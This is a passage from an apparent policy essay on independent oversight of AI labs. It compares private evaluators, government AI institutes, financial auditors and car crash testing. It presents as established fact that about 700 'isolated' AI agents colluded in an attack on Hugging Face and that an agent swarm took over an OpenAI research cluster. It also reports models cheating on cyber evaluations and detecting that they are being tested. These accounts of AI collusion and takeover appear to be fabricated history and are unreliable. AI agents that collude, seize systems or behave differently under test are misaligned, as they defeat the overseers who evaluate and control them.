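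Private evaluators can also publish embarrassing findings. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted those figures published. Still, Wiblin complained after the November elections that the public had not heard the full story of how a swarm of AI agents took over one of OpenAI's research clusters.

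The main objection is that the companies can limit evaluators' access or drop them, as the Associated Press points out. Apollo Research had only three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator that wants to keep its role has a reason to soften its report. A company could also keep an evaluator but exclude it from the project that matters most.

Financial auditing may offer a partial answer. Companies also choose and pay their auditors, but the law requires listed companies to be audited, investors can read the auditor's opinion, and a regulator inspects the auditors' work. A company that dismisses its auditor must disclose the change. None of this seems to apply to hosted AI evaluators.

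Developers could adopt some of these protections without a law. They could publish the evaluator's contract, guarantee access for a fixed term, let the evaluator publish without approval except for redactions needed for security, and announce and explain any early termination. A company could still end the arrangement, but the public would know that it had. Paying the evaluator from a common fund would also make it less dependent on any one developer.

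Outside evaluators also need supervision. ITPro reported that misconfigurations by the private testing firm Irregular led to AI incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK institute has made serious mistakes in its tests too, but it answers for them to ministers and Parliament, whereas a private firm answers mainly to its clients.

Private firms also lack some of the government's knowledge. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. A hosted evaluator may be better placed to see how a company behaves, while a government laboratory may be better placed to judge whether a weapon designed by a model would work. They can complement each other only if each can see enough of the other's findings.

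An outside check would add independence to OpenAI's internal safety process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and another before external release. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These reviews may be rigorous, but everyone involved belongs to the company or the foundation that controls it.

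Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that letting companies police their own models weakens independent checks when the government's role is unclear. He wants decisions that matter so much to the public explained "in the public eye". A private audit could meet that standard if its results were published, but the known terms of the accord do not require this.

### The comparison with car crash tests

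The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars and publishes the results by model so buyers can compare them, and it can also order recalls. The agency normally buys the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't prevent a test by refusing to lend a car or influence it by supplying a specially prepared one.

The comparison is less helpful on timing. American carmakers certify that their own new cars meet federal standards, and the agency mostly tests cars already on sale. The AI institutes try to find dangers before release, which requires the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand the model. Publishing full results before release could also reveal an unannounced product.

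Secrecy also matters more in AI testing than in car crash testing. A carmaker that knows how fast the car will hit the barrier can build a stronger car, which is usually what the public wants, but a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them without making it safer. The UK institute keeps its methods confidential for this reason. Publishing a jailbreak also helps attackers until the developer blocks it, whereas publishing a crash score doesn't help anyone cause a crash.

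A car's behaviour in a crash is also easier to measure than an AI model's behaviour. The institute found that an AI agent's score changes when testers let it use more computing power, and it found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Some models also detect signs that they are in a simulation. Cars can behave differently in tests too. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. But that software followed a rule its engineers had written, which investigators could find. It is much harder to establish why a model behaves differently in a test.

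These differences justify keeping test questions, jailbreaks and unannounced products secret, but not withholding every result. After a release, either institute could buy ordinary access to the model, as the highway agency buys a car, and publish how well its safeguards withstand known attacks. It would not need a reduced-safeguard version, because it would be testing the product on sale. The company could still close the account or cite terms of use that forbid such attacks. A law protecting these tests would remove that obstacle without giving the government access to unreleased models.
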